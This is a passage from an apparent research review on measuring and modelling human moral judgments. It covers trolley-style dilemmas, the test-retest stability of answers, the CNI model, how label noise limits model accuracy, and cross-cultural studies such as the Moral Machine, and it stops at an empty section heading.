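Only 27% of participants changed their answer when the number of interested people changed. Another 55% always found the act acceptable and 18% never did, so universalization describes the judgments of a minority, even in a situation designed to bring it out.

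The formula also illustrates the reply to Dancy. If the features are the number of interested people and the number of hooks the lake can bear, the weight of each depends on the other. But one can replace both with a single feature, the harm that would follow if everyone felt free to act, and give it the fixed weight *τ*. The context dependence then follows a pattern that someone could learn.

### Reasons and distortions

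Some changes in context give people a reason to judge differently, while others merely influence their judgment. A rough test is whether someone could sensibly cite the change to defend their verdict. In an older dilemma about a nuclear power plant, the agent could prevent a disaster by pushing the plant's foreman into the fuel rods, but the story began by hinting that the plant was unsafe. The foreman might be responsible for this, which is a reason to treat him differently from an innocent stranger. Christensen and colleagues removed the hint so that it would not bias the comparison with other dilemmas.

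People tend to approve less of flipping the switch if they have just judged the footbridge case, even though the order of the questions is not a reason to judge the switch case differently. Christensen and colleagues left lying and stealing out of their set because of a similar concern, that these might seem milder next to a series of killings.

Adding an option can give people a good reason to judge the existing options differently, or it can distort their judgment. In the later work in which she changed her mind about the trolley problem, Thomson gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. She argued that someone who would not make that sacrifice is not entitled to impose it on a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some people would make the sacrifice, and that the original bystander does not have that option. Whoever is right, the third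 option is relevant to whether the bystander may turn the trolley onto a stranger. If the extra option were instead a second switch that would save the same five people but kill two others, nobody would have any reason to choose it. If its presence still made the first switch seem more acceptable, that would be a distortion. Similarly, adding a clearly inferior product can make shoppers more likely to choose the product it resembles.

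Wording also affects moral judgments. Research cited by Christensen and colleagues found that people lean towards doing nothing when a dilemma emphasises the word "kill" and towards acting when it emphasises "save". People judge an act more harshly when asked whether it is "wrong" than when asked whether it is "forbidden".

The largest description effect comes from an experiment by Petko Kusev and colleagues (2016), according to the Psychonomic Society's description of it. Trolley dilemmas usually explain what will happen if the agent acts but leave the consequences of doing nothing partly implicit. When Kusev and colleagues spelled out both, the odds that people would save the five were nearly 20 times higher, which would raise approval from 20% to 83%, for example. The odds were also about five times higher when people could save the five with a switch instead of a push, and people remained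 reluctant to push even with the full description.

We can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect comes from people understanding the outcomes better, because the fuller version also called doing nothing "sacrificing" five workmen to save one. This wording makes letting five people die sound like something one does to them, which blurs a distinction many people think matters, between doing harm and allowing it.

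If researchers collect every answer with the same wording and order, a model trained on those answers will learn the resulting distortions as part of people's moral weights. Randomly varying the wording and order helps average out these effects. But averaging over morally relevant details, like the foreman's responsibility, would hide part of the judgment function.

### Rules, outcomes and agreements

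In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues suggest why weights might change between settings. They propose that much of moral thinking aims at arrangements that everyone affected would agree to. Real negotiation takes time and is often impossible, so people use shortcuts and accept some mistakes to save effort.

An agreement differs from the best total outcome. Suppose that two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Bill. Giving all of them to Bill produces the largest total, $20, but Ann has no reason to agree. A standard result in bargaining theory, the *Nash bargaining solution*, picks the division that maximises the product of the two gains. If Ann gets *x* tokens, the product is:

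*x · 2(10 − x)*

This is largest at *x* = 5, so each person gets five tokens. The total is only $15, but both are better off than without a deal.

The theory predicts different shortcuts for different situations. When similar situations keep coming up, a fixed rule saves the most effort, and others can easily see whether someone follows it. Friends or colleagues who face many different situations together do better with a shared sense of how much each person's interests count, which they can use to choose what is best overall. In a new situation where the other person is out of reach, one can imagine what they would agree to. Universalization would be a way to work out which rule people would accept in such cases.

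Even the weight a person gives to other people's interests depends on the setting. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' needs a lot of weight at work and much less while visiting his parents over the holidays. This makes sense if he has in effect agreed to look after the children during school hours, but it would be hard to explain if he cared about each person to a fixed degree.

Levine, Chater and colleagues cite an experiment in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbor's house blue while the neighbor is unreachable. A strict rule against altering other people's property would forbid this no matter how much of the money the neighbor received. If only the total gain mattered, it would make no difference how the money was split. Participants' judgments fit imagined bargaining better than either approach, with the painting acceptable if the neighbor's share is large enough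 that they would have agreed.

If the theory is right, the judgment function has no single shape. It would look lexical in familiar situations with a settled rule, and more like a smooth trade-off where people weigh each other's interests. The theory also helps predict when each shape should appear, which a list of exceptions would not. But testing it requires separately measuring how much effort each method takes and how much an agreement is worth. Otherwise one could explain any change of method after the fact.

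Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that some judgments fall outside the theory. People condemn certain acts that harm nobody, such as consensual incest. Many also object when a worker with no better option agrees to terrible pay, even though both sides gain from the deal.

The footbridge case is also awkward for the theory. Six people who did not yet know which of them would be on the bridge might well agree in advance to the push, because it gives each of them the best chance of surviving. A defender could say that people who object are applying a general rule against killing, which usually benefits everyone, to a rare case where it doesn't. If so, people should become more willing to accept the push when they have time to imagine the negotiation.

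## Whether group averages reveal how one person judges

In the first study by Ryazanov and colleagues, 27% of participants favored Harry's plan at a ratio of 1.01, 48% at a ratio of 2, and 80% at a ratio of 100. Either of two very different populations could produce these percentages.

If each person answers only once, adding more participants would not show which of two populations produced the group averages. In one, everyone has a fixed, sharp threshold for saying yes. The threshold is at or below 1.01 for 27% of people, between 1.01 and 2 for 21%, and between 2 and 100 for 32%. The remaining 20% have a higher threshold or an absolute ban. In the other population, nobody has a threshold. Everyone's chance of saying yes follows the same gradual curve, from 27% at 1.01 to 48% at 2 and 80% at 100, and each answer is drawn independently.

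Asking each person about all three ratios would help distinguish sharp thresholds from a shared gradual curve. People with sharp thresholds would never say yes at one ratio and no at a higher one, but 24% of people with the gradual curve would. Repeating the same case would help even more. Someone who says yes with probability *p* gives two different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so at a ratio of 2, half of the people with the gradual curve would change their answer, but nobody with a sharp threshold would.

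Real people probably fall somewhere in between. If *P* is the average of *p* across a group and *V* is its variance, then:

*share who change their answer = 2P(1 − P) − 2V*

The share of people who change their answers is largest when everyone has the same *p*, so that *V* is zero, and falls to zero when everyone is certain, so that *V* equals *P*(1 − *P*). The rate of changed answers therefore shows how much of a group's disagreement comes from differences between people. The formula assumes that people answer afresh each time, so anyone who remembers their earlier answer will look more certain than they are.

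### The same case a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate the acts in the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than a small shift around neutral.

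This result helps interpret the 51% average approval that Awad and colleagues found for the footbridge case. If nearly everyone were torn, about half would change their verdict when asked again. In this study, 10% reversed their verdict on the footbridge case and another 12% moved to or from the neutral midpoint. The approval rate in this sample may have been lower than 51%, and some people may have remembered their answers, although the researchers changed the characters' names to prevent this. Even so, a 10% reversal rate is much closer to what we would expect if people held settled but opposite views.

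Over half of the participants, though, reversed at least one of their six verdicts, usually only one or two. They rarely seem to have had a reason. When 241 participants came back for a third round, those who had changed their answer to a dilemma were more likely to change it again. Fewer than one in five changes came from people who said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind. This pattern would be expected if some verdicts lie close to a person's own boundary, where small influences can tip them either way.

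A study with many more repetitions supports this explanation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, they analysed answers from 52 people over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs of patients, three easy and three hard, came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

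| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average share of a person's answers that match their usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (all three) | over 99% | 99% or more |
| First hard pair | 63% | 86% |
| Second hard pair | 53% | 86% |
| Third hard pair | 72% | 88% |

In the second hard pair, the group was almost evenly split. If everyone had the same 53% chance of choosing the more popular patient, a person's usual choice would make up only about 60% of their answers. The actual figure was 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people who consistently favored different patients.

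People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average in this pair, compared with 9.1), so carelessness doesn't explain the other 14%. The closeness of the decision explains more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated a weight for each feature from each person's answers and used these to score the patients. In the hard pairs, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

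Feelings of conflict have a similar pattern. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* graded its dilemmas by how strongly they favored the sacrifice. People felt least conflicted at the two ends. When the case for the sacrifice was weak, those who leaned towards it felt more conflict, and when the case was strong, those who leaned against it did. A smooth score with some noise and a threshold whose position shifts slightly from day to day both fit all of these results well, and no number of yes or no answers to these cases would show which is right.

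Some apparent inconsistency comes from the method of analysis. Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's 60 answers and compared the predictions. Models of the same person made the same prediction for 83% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people did so for 78%. When the researchers simulated people who followed a lexical rule without mistakes, even their models made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs. Over half of the gap between 83% and perfect agreement could therefore come from having too few answers per session.

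### From one dilemma to another

A person can be consistent about one dilemma and still have no general policy. People are often quite consistent within a single story, as the GARP results from the war dilemma showed. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found similar consistency in a trolley task with real money. Each of 301 people judged 15 cases in which a trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses, with zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track. Around 95% pulled the lever in all six cases where this saved more bonuses than it destroyed, even when it destroyed three to save five. Nearly everyone therefore had a very low threshold for pulling the lever, but the stakes were dollars rather than lives, and the task did not repeat any case.

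People's choices show little consistency across different kinds of dilemma. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, gave 593 people six tasks in which a good result required a questionable act. One was a trolley problem with statistical lives at stake, and others required lying to someone or paying a bribe to trigger a donation to children with cancer. Depending on the task, 20% to 44% of people refused the better result, but whether someone refused in one task barely predicted whether they refused in the others.

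If each person's six answers were tosses of a coin that comes up "refuse" a third of the time, 9% of people would refuse none, 26% would refuse one, 55% two or three, and 10% four or more. The actual shares were about 10%, 27%, 50% and 10%, so the group does not divide into people who follow rules and people who count consequences. This doesn't mean that anyone answered at random, since a person could firmly refuse to lie and just as firmly approve of the bribe. The pattern fits the view that the weights depend on context, if that dependence also differs from person to person.

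### Taking turns

When a dilemma is repeated, people may treat the repetitions as one decision. Bostyn and Roets (2022) ran five studies with 1,890 participants who faced a series of sacrificial dilemmas involving the same potential victims. Many participants tried to spread the harm across the victims, as well as to avoid causing harm or to minimise it. In one study, some participants chose how many of six shocks to divert from a group to a single person, and 32% diverted one. Diverting one shock neither avoids causing harm nor minimises it, and it does not divide the shocks equally.

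Bostyn and Roets argue that theories in which one moral concern overrides the other can't explain such answers. A smooth trade-off can explain them if each further shock to the same person counts for more than the last. But the judgment function then has to take into account who has already been shocked. If a researcher analysed each shock separately, someone who deliberately alternated between two victims would seem to be choosing at random.

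The same thing happens when the shocks are real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later study by Bostyn and others, 794 people could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third volunteer. They then watched the result and had to choose again. About a third of the participants switched, mostly to share out the pain. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn reports that people's first choice did not predict their second. That is compatible with two thirds of them repeating their choice, because if 79% of the group chose one particular option in each round, about a third would switch even if each person's two choices were independent.

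Test-retest studies largely avoid this problem by using different fictional people or patients each time, so their rates of changed answers measure noise better than the switching in Bostyn's experiments, much of which was deliberate.

### Three tendencies behind one answer

Even a stable answer to a standard dilemma is ambiguous. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may be following a rule against killing, may care little about the number of lives saved, or may prefer to do nothing in any situation. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the *CNI model* in 2017 to separate sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

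The method requires four versions of each dilemma. In one example, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a medicine that will kill her, which a norm forbids. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment. A norm requires you to send her, but doing so may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and seniors in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

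Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a *processing tree*, a branching diagram that assigns a probability to each pattern of answers:

1. With probability *C*, the answer follows the consequences. The person acts if the benefits exceed the costs and otherwise does nothing.
2. If not, then with probability *N* the answer follows the norm. The person acts when the norm requires it and does nothing when the norm forbids it.
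3. If neither applies, the person does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*, whatever the version.

Adding up the branches that lead to action gives a formula for each version. The last column uses invented data.

| Version | Norm | Do benefits exceed costs? | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, deadly virus | forbids it | yes | *C* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 30% |
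| Medicine, cramps | forbids it | no | (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 10% |
| Sending her home, cramps | requires it | yes | *C* + (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 70% |
| Sending her home, deadly virus | requires it | no | (1−*C*)*N* + (1−*C*)(1−*N*)(1−*I*) | 50% |

The percentages are enough to calculate *C*, *N* and *I*. The top two rows differ only by *C*, so *C* = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The second and fourth rows differ by (1 − *C*)*N*, which is 0.4, so *N* = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The second row then gives 0.1 = 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − *I*), so *I* = 0.75, which indicates a clear preference for inaction.

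The first row is the standard dilemma, with 30% approval. A group that ignored both consequences and norms and acted 30% of the time would produce the same figure. But it would also act 30% of the time in the other three versions, and the model uses those responses to distinguish the two groups.

The model can also fail to fit the four percentages. Its formulas imply that better consequences raise the probability of acting by the same number of percentage points under both norms (20 in the example), so it rules out an interaction between consequences and norms, at least on that scale. Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fitted the data adequately in all but a few studies.

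A group's *C* score of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of people always follow the consequences, or that everyone does so a fifth of the time. Researchers can fit the CNI model to one person if that person answers enough dilemmas. In a study that did so twice, a month apart, people's scores correlated at 0.81 for *C* and 0.84 for *N*, but only 0.41 for *I*. These correlations seem to conflict with Bénabou and colleagues' finding that there are no stable types. One likely reason is that a CNI score averages over dozens of similar stories, which cancels much of the noise in single answers, while their six tasks were single choices of very different kinds.

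### What the CNI studies found

The 2024 review covers 67 studies with 16,532 participants. It found that people high in psychopathic traits, who approve of more sacrifices in standard dilemmas, were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15).

People asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms and more inclined towards inaction than people asked what is acceptable. In a standard dilemma, these two differences have opposite effects on the approval rate, so it can stay the same even when both are present.

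More reflective thinking was associated with only slightly higher sensitivity to consequences (0.08) and to norms (0.12). This fits poorly with the two-system account, in which deliberation should favor consequences over the prohibition.

### Whether inaction is a separate tendency

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object to the model's basic division. The best-known deontological rule, "first, do no harm", is a rule against harmful action, so a bias towards inaction partly explains deontological answers and is not an alternative to them. Gawronski and Ng accept that one could call both patterns deontological. But they reply that the parameters describe patterns of answers, not mental processes, and that combining *N* and *I* would hide that the same change can affect them differently.

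That answers the point about definitions, but there is a more fundamental objection. To turn a forbidden act into a required one, the dilemmas often have the participant stop somebody else. In one story, a surgeon can kill a patient for his organs, and in the reversed version, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing so. Baron and Goodwin argue that the norm against killing is much stronger than the norm to prevent a killing, whereas the model uses a single *N* for both.

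Suppose people ignore consequences, obey the prohibition 60% of the time, obey the requirement 20% of the time, and otherwise toss a fair coin to decide whether to act. They act in 20% of the forbidden cases and 60% of the required ones. The model then gives *N* = 0.4 and *I* = 0.67, which indicates a preference for inaction that nobody in this example has. If people obeyed the requirement even less often, *N* would fall and *I* would rise. So even if *N* and *I* move in opposite directions when the question changes, this does not prove that they are separate tendencies.

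Participants may also reject the researchers' assumptions about a story. One dilemma assumes that a norm requires paying a ransom to guerrillas because it saves a journalist from beheading, but a participant might think the relevant norm forbids paying. Stopping another person's decision can also have side effects, such as weakening a chain of command. When Baron and Goodwin asked participants directly about the norms and consequences in such dilemmas, the participants often disagreed with the researchers. Baron and Goodwin think this disagreement explains much of the model's apparent success. It is safest to read a CNI score as a summary of someone's answers to those particular stories. The score would be more than that if researchers also measured how strong each participant thinks each norm is.

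### Two limits on accuracy

Disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person place different limits on the accuracy of a model trained on labelled cases. A model that gives the same answer whoever is judging can do no better than to give the majority verdict. In Harry's case, it could match at most 73%, 52% and 80% of verdicts at the three ratios. If people have sharp personal thresholds, a model given each person's threshold could match every verdict. Identifying who is judging would not improve accuracy if everyone shared one gradual curve.

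The kidney data are closer to the first situation. In the second hard pair, predicting the same answer for everybody could match 53% of choices, while predicting a separate answer for each person could match about 86%. In the easy pairs, both figures are about 99%. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we know how many of the test cases were hard.

People's inconsistency limits how well a model can predict their answers, but that limit can be higher than the rate at which they repeat themselves, because both answers in a repeat test contain noise. Suppose 14% of yes or no answers change on a second try, as in the dilemmas of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong. If everyone is equally unreliable on every case, each person gives their usual answer 92% of the time, and a perfect personal model would match 92% of labels. If people are instead equally likely to say yes or no on some cases and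 never change their answer on the rest, the limit is 86%.

Asking the same person a question three times and taking the majority answer removes much of that person's inconsistency. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how the group divides, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement between them. That disagreement counts as error unless the model's task is to predict the share who say yes.

Both limits affect actual models. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of kidney allocation decisions. Personal models had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. A single model trained on everyone's answers did worse than personal models for both stable and unstable participants.

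For the least stable group, errors also tended to grow with the time since training, so some of the inconsistency was drift and not just noise around a fixed view. Other participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tiring, which would make their earlier answers the better labels, or they may have worked out what they really thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Asking for reasons can help, but it may also change the answer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study, two participants were asked why a patient's dependents should or shouldn't matter, and both changed their minds.

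## Whether the shape is the same across cultures

Most of the experiments described so far took place in North America or Europe. People elsewhere might differ in *level*, meaning they weigh the same features but are more or less willing to accept a sacrifice in general. They might also differ in which features affect their verdicts. In the additive score *s = a·log₂(n) − b − c·m*, a difference in level is a different value of *b*. If the features differ, a term like *c·m* may drop out, or the formula may need a new one.

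### Millions of choices about self-driving cars

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers launched in June 2016. A visitor sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, killing a different group of one to five characters in each. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The 20 types of character include babies, doctors, criminals and pets.

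A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and there are two each about species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomly varies three other features, for a total of nine: whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and who dies if the car stays on course.

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each feature, they calculated how much more often people spared characters who had it than characters who did not, averaging over the other features. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, for more lives over fewer, and for the young over the old. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points. Since one group always dies, the younger group must have survived about three quarters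 of the time.

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had little effect on their preferences and did not reverse any of them. For example, both men and women tended to spare female characters, although women did so more often.

To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged.

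| Cluster | Examples of members | Preferences compared with the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | in between on age and social status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | weaker for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France, former French territories | stronger for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker for humans over pets |

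The clusters make countries look more different than they are. They are based on standardised scores, which measure how far a country is from the average country relative to how much countries vary. A low score on age means that people in a country favor the young less than people elsewhere do, but they may still favor them strongly. In nearly all countries, people spared women more often than men. The clusters are mostly evidence that the weights vary between countries. This includes the weight on numbers, since people from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group.

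Some of the weights vary with a country's circumstances. People in countries with more unequal incomes treated characters of high and low status more unequally. People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they see more unpunished rule-breaking.

These averages are weak evidence about the shape of the judgment function. Two countries could have the same average preference for the young even if people in one always saved the larger group and used age only to break ties, while people in the other weighed age against numbers. Awad and colleagues (2018) note that visitors could weigh all nine features or follow a simple rule, such as never letting the car swerve. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a model of the individual choices.

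### One order, many levels

The Moral Machine also has a "Classic" mode, which presents the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order and asks what the man who can intervene should do. Awad and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries, each with at least 200 respondents. In every country, approval of intervening was highest in the switch case, lower in loop and lowest in footbridge.

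| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval across countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| The same in log-odds | 1.45 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

An earlier project found the same order in most of its 19 countries, but loop scored slightly higher than switch in two countries with very small samples. The gap between switch and loop is small, so small samples produce such reversals by chance.

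Chance differences between countries should shrink as samples grow. The gap between switch and loop fit this pattern and was about the same in all the countries with large samples. The gap between loop and footbridge varied more among those countries, so chance is a poor explanation for the variation. People in different countries therefore seem to differ in how much worse they find it to push someone, as well as in their general willingness to accept a sacrifice.

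The shared order is good evidence that people in all of these countries approve less of an action when it uses a death as a means and when it involves personal force. But every case exchanges one life for five, so the order can't show whether people follow lexical rules, thresholds or smooth trade-offs.

Approval was higher in countries with high *relational mobility*, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for switch, 0.56 for loop and 0.64 for footbridge, and the association remained when the researchers controlled for individualism, wealth and religiosity. Asian countries, which vary a lot in relational mobility, accounted for most of the association. The correlations among them were between 0.83 and 0.95, but the reported statistics imply that this group included only six countries.

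Awad and colleagues suggest that reputation explains this. Other research has found that people trust someone less if that person approves of sacrificing one to save five. Losing a friend's trust does more harm in a society where new friends are hard to find. This pressure might change what people believe, or only what they are willing to say. If it only changes what they say, part of the difference in level comes from how people report their judgments, and a model trained on the labels would learn it as a difference in morality. The research on trust came from Western countries, where relational mobility is high, which weakens this explanation.

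The respondents were far from typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. This is a bigger problem for the approval levels than for the order of the cases. If young, educated men approve of pushing more than their neighbors do, 51% is too high, but the order would be wrong only if other people ranked the cases differently. People who find the same English-speaking university's website and enjoy its puzzles may also differ less from country to country than their compatriots do, which would make the countries look more alike than they are.

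### Personal force and intention in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments in which Joshua Greene's team found that intention affects moral judgment only when the agent uses personal force. Laboratories in 45 countries collected complete answers from 27,502 people. Each person read one trolley dilemma and a matching story about speedboats, and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

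Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of the participants from the main analysis, many because they already knew the trolley problem. For the trolley story, this left 1,569 people in the test of personal force and 3,984 in the test of its interaction with intention. They reported results as *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that an effect exists than the hypothesis that it doesn't. They treated a factor above 10 as strong evidence.

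The effect of personal force passed that mark in both stories in the Western, Southern and Eastern countries. People in all three groups found the sacrifice less acceptable when the agent had to use their own muscles to carry it out. The results for the interaction between personal force and intention were much less uniform.

| Bayes factor for the interaction | Western | Southern | Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
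| Trolley, main analysis | 150 billion | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Trolley, adding people who knew the problem | over 10³⁰ | 3.1 million | 2.9 |
| Speedboat, main analysis | 222 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Speedboat, adding people who knew the problem | 48 million | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The Eastern data leave open whether participants there show the interaction, because a Bayes factor of 0.6 means that the data fit both hypotheses about equally well. The Southern Bayes factor of 9.4 falls just short of the threshold, and that sample had 690 people instead of the planned 1,800. The interaction was also small there, explaining about 1.4% of the variation in ratings. More people from the Southern and Eastern countries found the stories confusing, perhaps because the speedboat story was originally written for Americans, and this confusion could have hidden an effect.

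Bago and colleagues also tested the effect of intention without personal force by comparing the ordinary switch case with one in which a switch drops the man from the footbridge. Using his death as a means lowered the ratings in every group of countries. In the speedboat version, the effect was 0.35 standard deviations in the Eastern countries and 0.54 in the Southern and Western ones, or between 0.8 and 1.1 points on the nine-point scale.

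This is evidence against Greene's original claim, and it leaves open that a change of scale would remove the interaction.

Bago and colleagues had expected personal force and intention to matter more in collectivist cultures, where they thought people would feel more guilt and shame about causing harm. They found no clear evidence of this difference. According to Gawronski and Ng, participants in all 45 countries showed the familiar preference, favoring the sacrifice more in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

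### Outside industrial societies

Online studies only reach people who have internet access and can read a national language. For *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021), Winking and Koster worked in a village of about 350 indigenous Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, who grow most of their own food. Besides the trolley cases, they used a version about a cattle stampede, in which a man can save five others by closing a gate or pushing someone into the animals' path. In the first study, 95 villagers said whether they would act, with about 30 answers for each case.

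| | Switch or gate | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 94% | 78% |
| Stampede | 94% | 62% |

These rates are higher than in nearly all of the 42 countries in the online data. They follow the usual order, although the gap was statistically significant only for the stampede.

In the second study, 120 villagers rated a man's decision to sacrifice one person, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The gap between the switch and the push almost disappeared, with averages of 3.70 and 3.64. The villagers also rated calling someone into danger and silently letting him walk into it. Western participants usually judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions, but the villagers rated the two about equally. Winking and Koster report that an earlier study in a Maya community in Mexico also found no difference between acts and omissions, although people there objected more when someone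 was used as a means. The Maya participants rated both acts and omissions as bad, whereas the Nicaraguan villagers rated both as good.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because among the 47 villagers who took part in both rounds of the first study, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. But the comments villagers volunteered fit their high ratings. Almost 40% of the ratings came with a remark about saving more lives, and only 1% came with a remark about a right or a prohibition. Some people gave reasons that rarely come up in a laboratory. One said that burying five people is much more work than burying one, and another said that the Mayangna are few, so five deaths are a lot.

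The Yali, who live in the highlands of Papua in Indonesia, gave nearly the opposite answers. According to Winking and Koster, they chose to sacrifice one man to save five less often than any group studied before. The researchers who visited the Yali attributed this largely to fear that the victim's relatives would take revenge. If so, a participant who refused may have been imagining further deaths that the story doesn't mention, rather than obeying a rule against killing. Two people can therefore have the same judgment function and still disagree because they make different assumptions about the story.

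The strongest evidence that the features themselves differ comes from research on deliberate and accidental wrongs. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, with one urban and one rural Western society. Participants judged stories about physical harm, theft, poisoning and breaking food taboos. Societies varied widely in how much intent affected these judgments, and in some it had no effect. *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, a commentary on the study, reports that people on the Fijian island of Yasawa judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional.

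"Intention" here refers to the difference between deliberate wrongs and accidents, while in the trolley literature it refers to whether a death is a means or a side effect. A man who flips the switch knows that someone will die, so the death is a side effect but not an accident. A society could ignore the difference between accidents and deliberate wrongs and still care whether a death is a means, or the other way round.

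Dan Sperber, a cognitive scientist, objected in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that the study had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. A later experiment, described in the review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, suggests that people on Yasawa can use information about intentions but don't do so by default. Indigenous Fijians on the island judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did, but their judgments changed more than those of the other groups when the experimenters first directed people's attention to the character's thoughts. If this is right, the weight on intentions depends on context within a single society, and a study that never drew attention to thoughts could easily estimate it as zero.

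### Why Chinese participants act less often

Many studies have found that Chinese participants approve of sacrifices less often than Americans do. Awad and colleagues warn that comparing these two countries overstates the gap between East and West, because Americans are among the most approving people in the West and Chinese people are among the least approving in the East. The gap between the two countries is still useful for testing whether they differ only in their overall level of approval.

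In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) gave 94 English and 94 Chinese participants the switch and footbridge cases. In half of the cases the trolley would kill whoever it hit, and in the other half injure them without lasting effects. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find it acceptable to act, and then how likely they themselves would be to act.

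Both groups favored acting more in the switch case, and neither responded differently to deaths and injuries, as one would expect of a rule based on the ratio of people saved to people harmed, which is five to one either way. Both groups also thought other people would accept acting more readily than they themselves would do it.

The Chinese participants were less favorable to acting than the English participants in the switch case, by 0.31 standard deviations, but the groups hardly differed in the footbridge case (0.07). The Chinese participants were also less willing to act themselves, although the two groups had similar views of what other people would accept. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove. This explanation is a conjecture, because they did not measure this concern and the groups also differed in average age (27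 for the Chinese and 40 for the English). In another study they cite, the most common reason Chinese participants gave for not flipping the switch was that they had no right to intervene. That might count as a separate feature, or it might just be how people describe a general reluctance to act.

A more precise account, Psychological Value Theory, holds that people try to save whatever they value most. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* tested whether Americans' values could predict the choices of students in Britain and China. American students had rated the value of 23 types of people, such as nuns, judges and thieves, relative to a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The British and Chinese students decided whether to save one person or group when doing so would kill another.

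| Students analysed | Choice between | Variation explained without a head start | With a head start for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 British | individuals | 84% | 88% |
| 58 British | groups | 91% | 91% |
| 39 Chinese | groups | 32% | 93% |

The Chinese students' head start took them 57% of the way from neutral to a decision to do nothing, compared with 10% in the first British experiment. In a simplified version of the model, the probability of acting when the two people have equal value and the head start is *h* is:

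*P(act) = (1 − h) / 2*

This gives 45% for the first British group and about 22% for the Chinese students. On this account, British and Chinese students value people in much the same way, and the Chinese students just need more evidence before they act.

The result is good evidence that the three countries share a rough ranking of these types of people, but weaker evidence about moral judgment as a whole. The list included terrorists and rapists as well as nuns and astronauts, so we would expect a lot of agreement. The American data also predicted only the ranking, not the level, because the researchers estimated the head start from the students' own choices. Every dilemma had the same structure, so the experiments could not have revealed a difference in how much people care about intentions or personal force.

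### What a few local answers can correct

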